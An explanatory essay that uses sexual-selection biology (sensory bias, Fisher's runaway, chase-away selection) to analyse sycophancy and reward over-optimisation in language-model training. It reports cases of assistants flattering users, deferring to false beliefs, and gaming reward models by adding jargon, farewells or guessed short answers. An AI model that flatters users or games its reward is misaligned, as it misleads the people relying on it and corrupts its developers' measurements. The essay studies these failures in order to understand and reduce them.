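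The warmer models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The originals had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the warmer models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief. Most of that gap is therefore a general loss of accuracy, with perhaps 4 points due to greater deference. The gap also grew, to 11.9 points, when users said they were sad.

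Several checks make it unlikely that the warm models' extra errors were just a side effect of fine-tuning. These models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama on one of them. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. The researchers also trained two of the original models on the same conversations with cold, direct answers, and the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than the originals'. The journal version has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, but reports the same pattern.

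This looks like a correlated response, with warmth as the selected trait and agreement as the unselected one. However, the models could have learned the link from the training data if the rewriting softened some corrections along with the tone. The best evidence against this is that instructing two of the original models to be warm also raised their error rates, though by a smaller amount and less consistently. Instructions don't change a model's parameters, so those models must already have associated warmth with going along with the user.

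That association is a preexisting disposition, but it may not come from pretraining. All five models had already been trained as assistants, and earlier preference training may have led them to combine warmth with agreement. They could also have learned the association from ordinary text in pretraining, since people tell white lies to spare each other's feelings. Giving base models the same instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

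The association also seems open to change. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied the related problem that training models to be warm makes them easier to talk into harmful answers. They rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm replies that calmed the situation. Models trained on these pairs were less vulnerable. Warm replies in ordinary conversations are usually also agreeable, so examples that separate the two make training less likely to strengthen both.

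## How far from the intended values does the biology predict a model will drift?

Biologists can calculate where a display should stop growing. In the simplest models, females' preferences lengthen a male's tail until the extra matings no longer make up for the extra deaths. The same calculation suggests how far judges who like flattery could move an assistant from its intended values before something else in training stops the drift. It also predicts what should happen when developers change the balance of rewards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

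### A model of display and preference

The 2005 paper in which Fuller, Houle and Travis separated the two uses of sensory bias also contains a mathematical framework for comparing theories of mate choice. It rests on a standard equation from quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as length that vary by degree:

change per generation = G × s + m

Here s is a list of selection gradients. A trait's gradient is the proportional change in an animal's reproductive success for each extra unit of the trait, with the other traits held constant. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. The variances measure how much inherited variation each trait has, and the covariances measure how strongly two traits tend to be inherited together. The last term, m, is the average change due to mutation. For one display and one preference, the equation becomes a pair:

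change in display = variance of display × s for display + covariance × s for preference + mutation

change in preference = variance of preference × s for preference + covariance × s for display + mutation

The covariance terms represent correlated responses, like the floppy ears that appeared in Belyaev's foxes when they were bred for tameness. Theories of mate choice differ in which terms they treat as important. Under sensory bias, the preference depends on selection for other tasks, such as finding food, so if feeding conditions stay the same, only the display changes.

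### Three stages under sensory bias

In a hypothetical fish species, females prefer long tails, but at first all males have the same short tail. The preference, however strong, can't select for longer tails until a mutation produces a slightly longer one.

Exaggeration follows. Suppose that the genetic variance is then 1 square millimetre and that each extra millimetre raises a male's mating success by 20%. Long tails also attract predators, and each further millimetre is more dangerous than the last, so that

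s for display = 0.2 − 0.02 × extra length in millimetres

Tails grow by 0.2 mm in the first generation, and by 0.1 mm per generation once they are 5 mm longer than at the start. They reach equilibrium at 10 mm longer, where lower survival cancels the mating advantage of further growth. Females still prefer longer tails at this point, and predators still catch more of the males that have them, so the end of growth doesn't show that the bias has gone.

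The stopping point also depends on the shape of the preference. In their glossary, Lindsay and colleagues define an open-ended preference as one that doesn't decline anywhere in the range considered. The 20% advantage above is open-ended. The table compares it with a preference that starts equally strong but weakens steadily to zero at 10 mm.

| Danger from predators | Tails stop at, with an open-ended preference | Tails stop at, with a preference that vanishes at 10 mm |
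|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 mm | 5 mm |
| Halved | 20 mm | 6.7 mm |
| None | No limit | 10 mm |

A preference may look open-ended only because nobody has tested a long enough tail.

In feedback training, the KL penalty can play the part of the predators. Suppose that the amount of praise in a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve, and that the score rises steadily with praise. The reweighting formula then moves the whole curve without changing its shape:

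drift = optimisation strength × variance × rise in score per unit of praise

If the variance is 1 and each unit of praise adds 0.2 points, the average answer gains two units of praise at strength 10 and four at strength 20. The KL divergence equals drift² / (2 × variance), so each further unit of drift adds a larger penalty than the last, as each further millimetre of tail does.

The KL penalty discourages every departure from the starting model, including improvements. A reward for accuracy is more selective, but it should limit deference much more than it limits flattery, because an accurate answer can still contain undue praise.

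### Fisher's runaway

In Fisher's process, the preference changes along with the trait. Females with a strong preference for long tails tend to mate with long-tailed males, so their offspring tend to inherit genes for both. Because of this covariance, selection for longer tails also strengthens the preference. Lindsay and colleagues credit the first full demonstrations of the runaway to genetic models from the early 1980s, now associated with Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick.

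Suppose being choosy does not affect a female's survival or fertility, so no direct selection acts on the preference. Each millimetre that tails gain raises the preference by the covariance divided by the variance of the display. With a covariance of 0.01 in the fish example, each millimetre adds 0.01 to the mating advantage and 0.02 to the survival disadvantage. The disadvantage still catches up, but at 20 mm instead of 10. With a covariance of 0.03, the advantage grows faster than the disadvantage, and tail and preference accelerate together without limit. In a real population, genetic variation would run out or the survival disadvantage would eventually rise more steeply.

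Under sensory bias, this effect seems to be very weak. *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* models females that prefer whichever colour of male is more conspicuous, and tracks a mutation that strengthens this preference. In a single population, the mutation's frequency rose by no more than 0.0025 in 10,000 generations. Nearly all the males were the same colour, so there was almost no association between preference and colour for selection to act through. Preference strength evolved only in a model with two islands that favoured different colours and had limited migration between them.

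Training against a fixed reward model rules out the runaway, because the scores don't change as the assistant does. A runaway could occur if the judges change between training runs. Users might come to expect the praise they get, or developers might build the next reward model from the latest assistant. Drift would then have no stopping point if one more unit of flattery raised the judges' taste for flattery by more than it raised the counter-pressure. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more had a stronger preference for affirming replies, which is slight evidence against a runaway driven by users' expectations.

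### Four predictions

If fixed judges resemble receivers with a sensory bias, the models above lead to these predictions:

1. The judges' bias sets the direction of drift. If judges prefer the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers, training will make the assistant more flattering.
2. Counter-pressure sets the stopping point. Drift ends where the extra score for a little more flattery equals its cost in other rewards and in the KL penalty.
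3. Open-ended preferences produce the most drift. If the judges' liking for praise fades at some level, drift should end there or earlier even with no counter-pressure.
4. Weakening a counter-pressure restarts drift, even in an assistant that had been stable and with judges whose taste hasn't changed.

A simpler explanation of drift is that the reward was wrong and training followed it. This explanation predicts the same direction as the biology if we know which way the reward was wrong. By itself, it doesn't predict where drift will stop or what will restart it. But an engineer who wrote out the whole reward, with its weights and the KL penalty, could derive the other three predictions by calculus, without the biology. Evidence for those predictions therefore supports mathematics that both explanations share, and can't show that sensory bias is the right comparison. The biology is more useful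 as a guide to measurement. It suggests measuring the judges' taste before training, separately from the counter-pressure, and using responses more flattering than any current model produces.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

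In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that adjustments meant to improve the model's default personality had relied too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes training on several reward signals whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

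That closely matches the prediction that drift restarts when a counter-pressure weakens. The direction of the drift also fits, since OpenAI adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. But this was the company's early assessment after the event, and it published neither the weights nor an experiment that removed one change at a time.

Adding a reward signal can both pull the model towards agreeable answers and reduce the primary signal's share of the total. In the fish example, either doubling the females' preference or halving the danger from predators moves the stopping point from 10 mm to 20 mm, so you can't tell from the final length which one changed. OpenAI could separate the two effects by training another version with the ratings replaced by an uninformative signal of the same weight. Any increase in sycophancy in that version would come only from the primary signal's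 smaller share.

The two accounts differ slightly on what was new. The earlier one describes thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI already taught its models, while the later one calls them an additional reward signal in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. But if the old reward already included them, the important change may have been their weight.

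Users' taste also influenced the decision to launch. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' reactions. A launch check that relies on the same taste as the training signal can't counteract that signal.

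The commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* offers the simpler explanation that thumbs ratings and A/B tests, as companies currently use them, reward sycophancy. This is enough to explain the direction of the drift, but it explains the timing less well, because by OpenAI's account the primary signal had held sycophancy in check until the balance of signals changed. Under either explanation, this case doesn't show where the drift would have ended, since the public saw only one finished version for a few days.

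### Rewarding hearts

Meta ran something closer to a controlled experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant. The training always gave a weight of 0.7 to a reward for helpfulness and 0.3 to one for safety. The versions differed only in the weight given to a third reward, the predicted chance that a user would respond to an answer with a heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers then deployed the versions to users of Meta's chatbot, and each version received at least a million prompts.

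Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a weight of 0.1 than to the one without the reward, and 28% more to the version with a weight of 0.3. The assistant's tone became noticeably more cheerful. Helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight, while safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions.

The assistant drifted towards farewells because of how people use hearts. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, and users often gave it when closing a conversation on a warm note. Users presumably didn't mean that a goodbye makes an answer better, but the reward model learned this accidental association. Strong optimisation then exploited it, and the assistant began to produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

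Tripling the weight nearly tripled the gain in hearts, which is roughly what an open-ended preference would produce. But two points are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, and the number of hearts doesn't measure how flattering the answers were. The experiment also doesn't establish a stopping point. Each run lasted on the order of 10,000 steps, so the version with the larger weight may just have moved faster, without either version reaching equilibrium.

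### Over-optimisation curves

Over-optimisation occurs when an assistant's score from a reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. Measuring it requires some standard of true quality, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large one, optimised assistants against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

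The score from the large model rose at first and later fell, while the score from the small one went on rising. For best-of-N selection, the curve closely followed

true score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The number a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b how fast the improvement turns into a loss. (For reinforcement learning, the last d becomes log d.) The best point is at d = a / (2b), and at twice that distance the whole improvement has gone. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, for example, the true score would peak at 1.0 when choosing the best of about 150 answers, and would be down to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and then tested it at up to 60,000.

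The fish model doesn't produce this curve as it stands, because every extra millimetre of tail harms survival from the start. A rise followed by a fall requires something that is good in moderation, such as warmth or detail. If the small reward model's score kept rising as this trait increased, while the large one's rose more slowly and then fell, this would produce a curve of this shape. In the bell-curve example above, drift is proportional to d, so the small model's score would rise in a straight line and the large model's would follow a parabola. This is a possible reading of the formula, which Gao and colleagues chose because it fitted the data.

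Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Selecting for a higher score then still improves quality, by an average of half a point for each point of score. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must have affected the results of their experiments. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. It also cites work that distinguishes several ways quality can change, including steady improvement and immediate decline. We can therefore predict a fall in quality from an error in the reward only if the error favours particular behaviours, so it is more informative here to think of the error as a bias with a direction than as a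 mistake.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A heavier penalty made the true score level off earlier but didn't raise it at any given distance from the starting model, so the effect was much like stopping the training early. This agrees with the prediction that counter-pressure determines where drift stops, and is what we would expect from a penalty that resists good and bad changes alike. The researchers warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

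More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they proved for a simplified setting that the gain in true quality can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They then trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable gain followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

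Returns diminish very quickly on that curve, where 500 times as many comparisons raise the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. The limit comes from how little the judges have revealed about their preferences, a factor the fish model leaves out. In the simplified setting, an ideal reward model that is ignorant but unbiased would stop improving the answers once optimisation passed this limit, while a biased one could make them worse.

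Some recent training runs have shown no useful phase. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose training score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, training changed 141 answers from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose training reward, which gave partial credit, held at 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Both cases fit the prediction about direction, but neither involved flattery.

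### When the counter-pressure disappears

The prediction that a model will stop drifting partway fits poorly with some experiments that use two rewards. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for answers shorter than 200 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). Short correct solutions existed, so a balance between the two rewards was possible.

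| Reward for the model with 1.7 billion parameters | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 479 |
| Correctness only | 48% | 328 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 14% | 9 |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 20% | 40 |

With equal weights, the model stopped working through the problems and just guessed. Cutting the weight on brevity to a tenth helped only a little. In another test, the researchers rewarded negative final answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. At every weight from 0.1 to 0.5, the model eventually gave negative answers almost always, and a lower weight only delayed this. In a larger model with 4 billion parameters, a weight of 0.1 did almost no harm, so a safe weight for one model may not be safe for another.

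Part of the reason is that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the others get nothing. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each short answer has an advantage of 1.73. At a weight of 0.5, the rewards, average and standard deviation are all five times as large, so the advantage is still 1.73. On problems the model never solves, the reward for correctness therefore does not offset the push toward brevity, and reducing the weight on brevity makes no difference.

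The danger to the fish rises as the tail gets longer, so tails stop at an intermediate length. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the pressure against further drift disappeared on hard problems as the model stopped attempting them. Drift should therefore stop partway only if the penalty for going further rises faster than the benefit and continues to apply. When the researchers rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the smaller model solved 45% of the problems, and its answers were a third shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone.

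The plainer explanation also fits this case poorly. Correctness and brevity were both reasonable goals, and the failure came from how the researchers combined them. OpenAI similarly described changes that looked good individually, but it hasn't published enough to show whether the same mechanism was involved.

### Retraining the judges

Developers often retrain the reward model between rounds, using new answers from the latest assistant. Whether this limits or increases drift depends on where the new labels come from. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds with a 410-million-parameter assistant. In each round, the same 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the new pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on them.

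In the first round, true quality collapsed once the assistant had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it no longer collapsed at the same distance. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Retraining on the assistant's answers therefore doesn't by itself cause a runaway. It corrected the small reward model's errors about unfamiliar answers, while the judge supplying the labels stayed fixed. To test for something like Fisher's process, researchers would have to replace the fixed judge with one built from each round's assistant. They could then measure whether the judge's preference for praise rises along with the amount of praise in the answers.

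Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they combined the labels from all rounds and restarted the assistant each time from the same fine-tuned model. When they continued from the latest assistant, one that had badly over-optimised often failed to recover, even though the reward model had improved. Correcting the reward may therefore not be enough to undo drift.

The quantitative-genetic equation suggests that restoring a counter-pressure may leave much of the drift in place, because change depends on variance as well as selection. A population that has lost all its short-tailed males can't return to short tails until mutation produces some. Wolf and colleagues similarly attribute part of the failure to a loss of variety in the assistant's answers. OpenAI didn't have to try retraining the April model because it still had the previous version.

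## Can the judges learn to resist, and can the bias be trained out?

Animals that lose out by responding to a display can evolve resistance to it. Some come to require a stronger display, which favours signallers that produce one. Others stop responding to the display or learn to distinguish it from what it imitates, such as food, and this can end the exploitation. Resistance is harmful when the receiver needs the same response for other purposes. Developers face a similar problem with sycophancy, because an assistant that ignored users' claims couldn't accept a correction.

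### Chase-away selection

In most species a male gains more from an extra mating than a female does, so a display that makes females mate more often can benefit males while harming females. *Chase-Away Sexual Selection* (Holland and Rice, 1998) proposes that such a display first spreads because it exploits a bias that females already have. Females that respond less strongly then leave more offspring, so resistance spreads too. Males with an ordinary display now get fewer matings, which favours bigger displays, and these favour more resistance. Holland and Rice predict that females will often win this contest, leaving males with ornaments that burden them and bring little advantage, though a male without one does even worse.

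In *Cryptic Sexual Conflict in Gift-Giving Insects*, Sakaluk, Avery and Weddle (2006) list two predictions that distinguish chase-away selection from other theories. Females' attraction to the display should weaken over generations, and responding to it should reduce their reproductive success. If a display exploited a bias without reducing females' reproductive success, their attraction should stay the same.

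Sakaluk and his colleagues looked for evidence of resistance in decorated crickets. The male gives the female a lump of jelly along with his packet of sperm, and she eats the jelly while the sperm drain into her body. The researchers suspected that the jelly contains substances that make a female slower to mate again, and that female decorated crickets had evolved resistance to them. House crickets don't give such gifts, so their females had no reason to evolve resistance. The researchers fed jelly from decorated crickets to newly mated females of both species. House crickets that ate it took significantly longer to mate again than those that got none, but it made no difference in decorated crickets. In the later experiments, the researchers kept the sperm packets in place for the same time whether or not a female had eaten jelly, so extra sperm can't explain the delay.

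The result fits the theory well, but it compares only two species, which differ in many other ways. It also doesn't show that the decorated cricket's ancestors were ever susceptible. *Sexually antagonistic coevolution of the male nuptial gift and female feeding behaviour* reports a more direct test, in which decorated crickets evolved in populations with an excess of males or of females. When females received gifts from their own population, females from the male-biased populations fed for longer. When the researchers swapped gifts between the two kinds of population, females from the female-biased populations fed for longer. Competition among males had apparently produced gifts that keep females feeding longer, and the females' evolutionary history also affected how long they fed.

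Other biologists tried to remove the conflict by making fruit flies monogamous. Over the generations, males became less harmful to their mates and females became less resistant. Critics argued that the experimenters had accidentally selected for small bodies, or that the monogamous populations were more inbred. Rice and Holland (2005) replied to both criticisms, which were about what caused the changes, not whether the changes occurred.

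### Harder to impress, or indifferent

Whether resistance leads to an arms race depends on how females resist. Rowe, Cameron and Day (2005), in *Escalation, Retreat, and Female Indifference as Alternative Outcomes of Sexually Antagonistic Coevolution*, gave each female two traits that can evolve:

chance of mating = 1 / (1 + exp(−sensitivity × (display − threshold)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The threshold is the strength of display at which a female mates half the time, and the sensitivity is how strongly differences in display affect her chance of mating. The values in the table are invented.

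| Female | Male with a display of 3 | Male with a display of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2, sensitivity 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Threshold 4, sensitivity 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Threshold 2, sensitivity 0.25 | 56% | 68% |
| Any threshold, sensitivity 0 | 50% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 cuts the smaller male's chances, but it also makes a bigger display more valuable, because the larger male's advantage grows from 22 percentage points to 46. Lowering the female's sensitivity instead shrinks that advantage to 12 points, and if she is indifferent, males have no reason to display.

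An earlier model by Sergey Gavrilets and colleagues let only the threshold evolve, and it produced the arms races that Holland and Rice had predicted. Rowe and colleagues found that such races become much less likely once sensitivity can evolve too. If females don't need their sensitivity for anything else, they evolve towards indifference. If a large display also endangers the male, it then shrinks back to the size best for survival.

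Females fare worse when they need the same sense for another task, such as finding food by its colour. Natural selection then keeps them partly sensitive to the male trait, males continue to exploit that sensitivity, and females mate more often than is good for them. In Rowe and colleagues' simulations, females suffered substantially when selection to keep the sensitivity was strong relative to selection on the male trait, and very little when it was weak.

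A large display can evolve with little harm to females, though. In one version of the model, females mated too rarely before the display appeared, and nothing limited the display's size. The display grew without end, while females became nearly indifferent to it and their reproductive success stayed close to its maximum. Rowe and colleagues doubt that biologists can reliably detect past conflict by looking for harm in living animals, because females that escaped by becoming indifferent may show none.

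The difference between threshold and sensitivity matters for language models because raters usually compare two answers. Suppose a rater scores each answer as sensitivity × (flattery − threshold). The threshold is the same for both answers, so it cancels out of the difference between their scores. A rater whose threshold rose would find all compliments less impressive but would still prefer the more flattering answer as strongly as before, so the effect on training would be the same. The effect would weaken only if the rater's sensitivity fell.

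Users deciding whether to keep using an assistant are more like Rowe and colleagues' females, because they accept or reject one assistant at a time. A developer who trained on their ratings would have a reason to add praise if users came to need more of it to feel pleased, but not if praise stopped mattering to them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, heavier users of AI liked affirming replies about as much as everyone else did, so experience with chatbots hadn't obviously made them resistant.

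Users may also not know there is anything to resist, since many of those participants described the affirming models as objective. Paid raters lose nothing by preferring flattery, so any pressure on them to judge differently must come from the developer.

### Traps that became reliable signals

Some receivers have escaped a sensory trap and gone on using the signal. Males of several species of goodeids, small freshwater fish from central Mexico, have a yellow band at the end of the tail. When the tail moves, the band looks like a quivering damselfly larva, which goodeids eat. Macías Garcia and Ramirez (2005), in *Evidence that sensory traps can evolve into honest signals*, studied three species with a conspicuous band and three with a faint one or none.

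Females of all six species spent more time near males with a conspicuous band, including one painted on by the researchers. The preference therefore seems to be older than the band, as Basolo's third criterion requires. In the species without a conspicuous band, both sexes also tried to eat the band. Given a choice between a real larva and a banded tail, fish from one of these species attacked the tail first.

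Fish whose own males have conspicuous bands rarely or never bit at the bands, yet the females found banded males just as attractive. Macías Garcia and Ramirez concluded that evolution had separated the feeding response from the sexual one. The fish could then respond to larvae without mistaking tails for food. *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap* (Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus, 2012) reported a later experiment in which a food-like ornament interfered with females' feeding, which would explain why selection favoured the separation.

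The band also harms males. In one species kept in outdoor ponds, males had lost an average of 5.1 square millimetres of tail to damage, mostly around the band, compared with 1.6 in females. Males whose fins were clipped lost weight in proportion to how much they regrew. If only a healthy male can withstand the damage and regrow the lost tissue, a female can infer from an intact band that a male is healthy. The researchers therefore call the band an honest signal, but they didn't measure whether females that chose banded males had better offspring.

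The separation may also be incomplete. *Xenotoca variata* ignored its own males' bands but bit at the brighter bands of another species, as expected if its threshold had simply risen. In pilot trials, another banded species often bit at the band when a real larva was nearby. At least some of these fish can still respond to a band as if it were food when the stimulus is strong enough or the setting suggests food.

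Sea lampreys escaped in a different way. Before spawning, they migrate into streams, guided partly by the smell of larvae that live near good spawning grounds. Mature males also release large amounts of 3kPZS, an attractive compound in that smell, and females ready to spawn follow it to the males' nests. It could easily lead them to larvae instead, but larvae release even more of a second compound, PZS, which cancels the attraction. Males release very little PZS, so a spawning female can tell the two sources apart by the mixture.

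Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, tested whether females that were still migrating make the same distinction. They pumped scents into the channels on either side of an island in a Michigan river, released tagged females downstream, and recorded which channel each one entered. The females were attracted both to a larva-like mixture, with ten times as much PZS as 3kPZS, and to a male-like mixture, with a hundred times as much 3kPZS as PZS. When the researchers offered one mixture in each channel, the females showed no significant preference.

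The direct comparison was small, because only 31 of the 140 females reached the fork and chose a channel. With 31 fish, a simple test detects a preference only if at least 22 choose the same side, so a modest preference could have gone undetected. The females also preferred the full natural smell of larvae to that of males. Fissette and colleagues suspect this is because the larval smell contains other attractive compounds, but they can't rule out that migrating females distinguish the sources by something other than PZS. Even so, migrating females clearly still followed the male scent, and its imitation of larvae hadn't made them stop responding to 3kPZS.

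A likely reason is that following males does a migrating female little harm. She can't spawn yet, and a stream that smells of males probably has spawning grounds too. Fissette and colleagues cite Göran Arnqvist's 2006 review of sensory exploitation and sexual conflict among the works that emphasise the harm to receivers, but reply that a sensory trap may do little harm, or even help. A spawning female has at most about a week to find a mate before she dies, so a scent that speeds up her search is useful to her, whatever its origin.

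Spawning female lampreys kept a useful attraction and added a second cue that cancels it where it would mislead them. This solution looks more suitable for an assistant than indifference does, because an assistant would need to keep responding to users while recognising when a user's claim is a poor guide to the answer.

### The cost of losing a useful bias

Resistance can fail because a receiver that is too suspicious also rejects genuine signals. Lehtonen (2014), in *Sexual deception*, modelled receivers that meet both real mates and accurate imitations of them. Over a wide range of conditions, receivers that didn't discriminate remained open to exploitation, because avoiding imitations also meant turning down real mates. Deception evolved less readily when it substantially harmed both sides.

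An assistant can make the same two mistakes when a user objects to its answer. It can give in to a mistaken objection or reject a valid one, such as the shopkeeper's explanation that both discounts apply to the original price. It should also defer to the shopkeeper on how the price list should look, since that is a matter of taste. Training the assistant to give less weight to everything users say would reduce sycophancy, but it would also make the assistant less likely to accept valid corrections and follow users' preferences.

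Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant accepts 90% of valid corrections and 40% of mistaken ones. A developer then penalises accepting any correction, valid or not, until the assistant accepts only 10% of mistaken ones. This divides the odds of accepting a mistaken correction by six. The penalty also divides the odds for valid corrections by six, from 9 to 1.5, so the assistant now accepts only 60% of them.

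| | Valid corrections accepted | Mistaken corrections accepted | Errors if 80% of corrections are valid | Errors if 20% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 90% | 40% | 16% | 34% |
| After the penalty | 60% | 10% | 34% | 16% |

The penalty helps users whose corrections are usually wrong but harms those whose corrections are usually right. A sycophancy test containing only mistaken corrections would show a large improvement for both groups. To help both, the assistant would have to get better at telling valid corrections from mistaken ones.

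The same doubt applies to the 0.6% capitulation rate that Blank and colleagues got by reversing the preference labels, the lowest among their student models. Their tests began with questions the models had answered correctly, so every objection was mistaken. Both a model that weighs objections well and one that ignores them would rarely capitulate on such a test. Adding questions that the model first gets wrong, with users who correct it, would distinguish the two.

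There is some reason to think models can make the distinction. The base models in Yao and colleagues' experiment already ranked sources partly by reliability, which a developer would want to keep. But a user's insistence also influenced them, although it is weak evidence about a sum. A reason the assistant can check would be closer to the lamprey's second cue. The assistant could work out the discount without the shopkeeper's figure, then look in the message for any fact that changes the calculation.

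### A penalty on agreement

The most direct remedy is to lower the reward whenever an answer agrees with a mistaken user. In 2024 Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect agreement. According to Shapira and colleagues, subtracting the probe's signal from the reward made the answers chosen by best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

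Shapira and colleagues asked how large such a penalty needs to be. They required that the trained model agree with a false claim no more often than the starting model does. Among all models that meet this limit, they looked for the one closest to the ideal result of ordinary training, as measured by KL divergence. They proved that there is exactly one, and that developers would get it by subtracting this amount from the score of every agreeing answer:

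penalty = (1 / strength) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the two average weights, while a penalty divides them by exp(strength × penalty). The odds therefore stay where they started if the penalty equals the natural logarithm of that ratio divided by the strength. If this value is negative, the penalty is set to zero.

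In the example where the base model agrees with the shopkeeper 30% of the time, agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. At strength 2, agreeing answers have a weight of 7.39 and corrections a weight of 1. The penalty is half the natural logarithm of 7.39, or one point. This cancels the tilt, so the model still agrees 30% of the time after training instead of 76%.

The proof that no smaller change would do compares this penalised model with any other model that meets the limit. Taking distance to mean KL divergence,

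distance of the other model from the trained one = its distance from the penalised model + distance of the penalised model from the trained one + strength × penalty × (penalised model's share of agreement − other model's share)

When the penalty is above zero, the penalised model agrees exactly as often as the limit allows. The other model can't agree more often than that, so the last term is never negative. The printed proof has "nonpositive" here, which looks like a slip, because the conclusion holds only if the term is nonnegative. The first distance on the right is zero only if the two models are the same, so every other permitted model is further from the trained one than the penalised model is.

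The penalty changes the ratio of agreeing to correcting answers but not the relative frequencies of answers within each group. If training has made clear corrections more common than muddled ones, they stay more common. This is an advantage over stopping training early or raising the KL penalty, which would also hold back good changes.

When scores vary within each group, the average tilt is a poor guide to the right penalty. In the earlier case where one correction in a hundred scores very highly, the tilt favours agreement by 0.95 points, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.79 at strength 0.5, 0.09 at strength 1 and zero at strength 2. In the case with a few very bad agreeing answers, the tilt slightly favours correction, yet the formula gives a penalty of 0.30 at strength 1. A developer who changes the optimisation strength would have to recalculate the penalty.

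The minimal penalty is designed to cancel the judges' bias and leave the starting model's own tendency, which corresponds to inherited variation in the biological comparison, unchanged. The model in the example still tells three shopkeepers in ten that 40% is right. Reducing that share to 5% at strength 2 would take another 1.05 points of penalty.

A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false claim, which keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. But agreement can still rise sharply on some prompts. In the earlier example, agreement scores a point higher on 35% of prompts and a point lower on the rest. Training at strength 2 leaves the average at about 30%, so a penalty of less than a hundredth of a point is enough to keep it from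 rising. The model would still agree with mistaken users 76% of the time on the prompts where agreement scores higher.

Both versions apply only when the user's claim is false, so the trainers have to know which claims are false. That is feasible for arithmetic and trivia, but much less so for medical worries or quarrels between friends. Without that knowledge, the penalty becomes indiscriminate and also stops the model from accepting valid corrections.

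The detector is another weak point, because users often imply their views without stating them, and an answer can endorse a view through what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues warn that a detector will make mistakes and that training against it could exploit those mistakes. For example, an assistant might stop writing "you're right" but still base its advice on the user's false premise. Their minimal penalty is proven to be the smallest correction in theory, but they did not train a model with it, so they have not tested how well it works with an imperfect detector.

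### When one bias replaces another

Blocking one way of pleasing the judge may make another more important. Similarly, Rowe and colleagues suggest that if female animals become insensitive to one male trait, a different trait can spread in its place, and males may keep changing without ever reaching an equilibrium.

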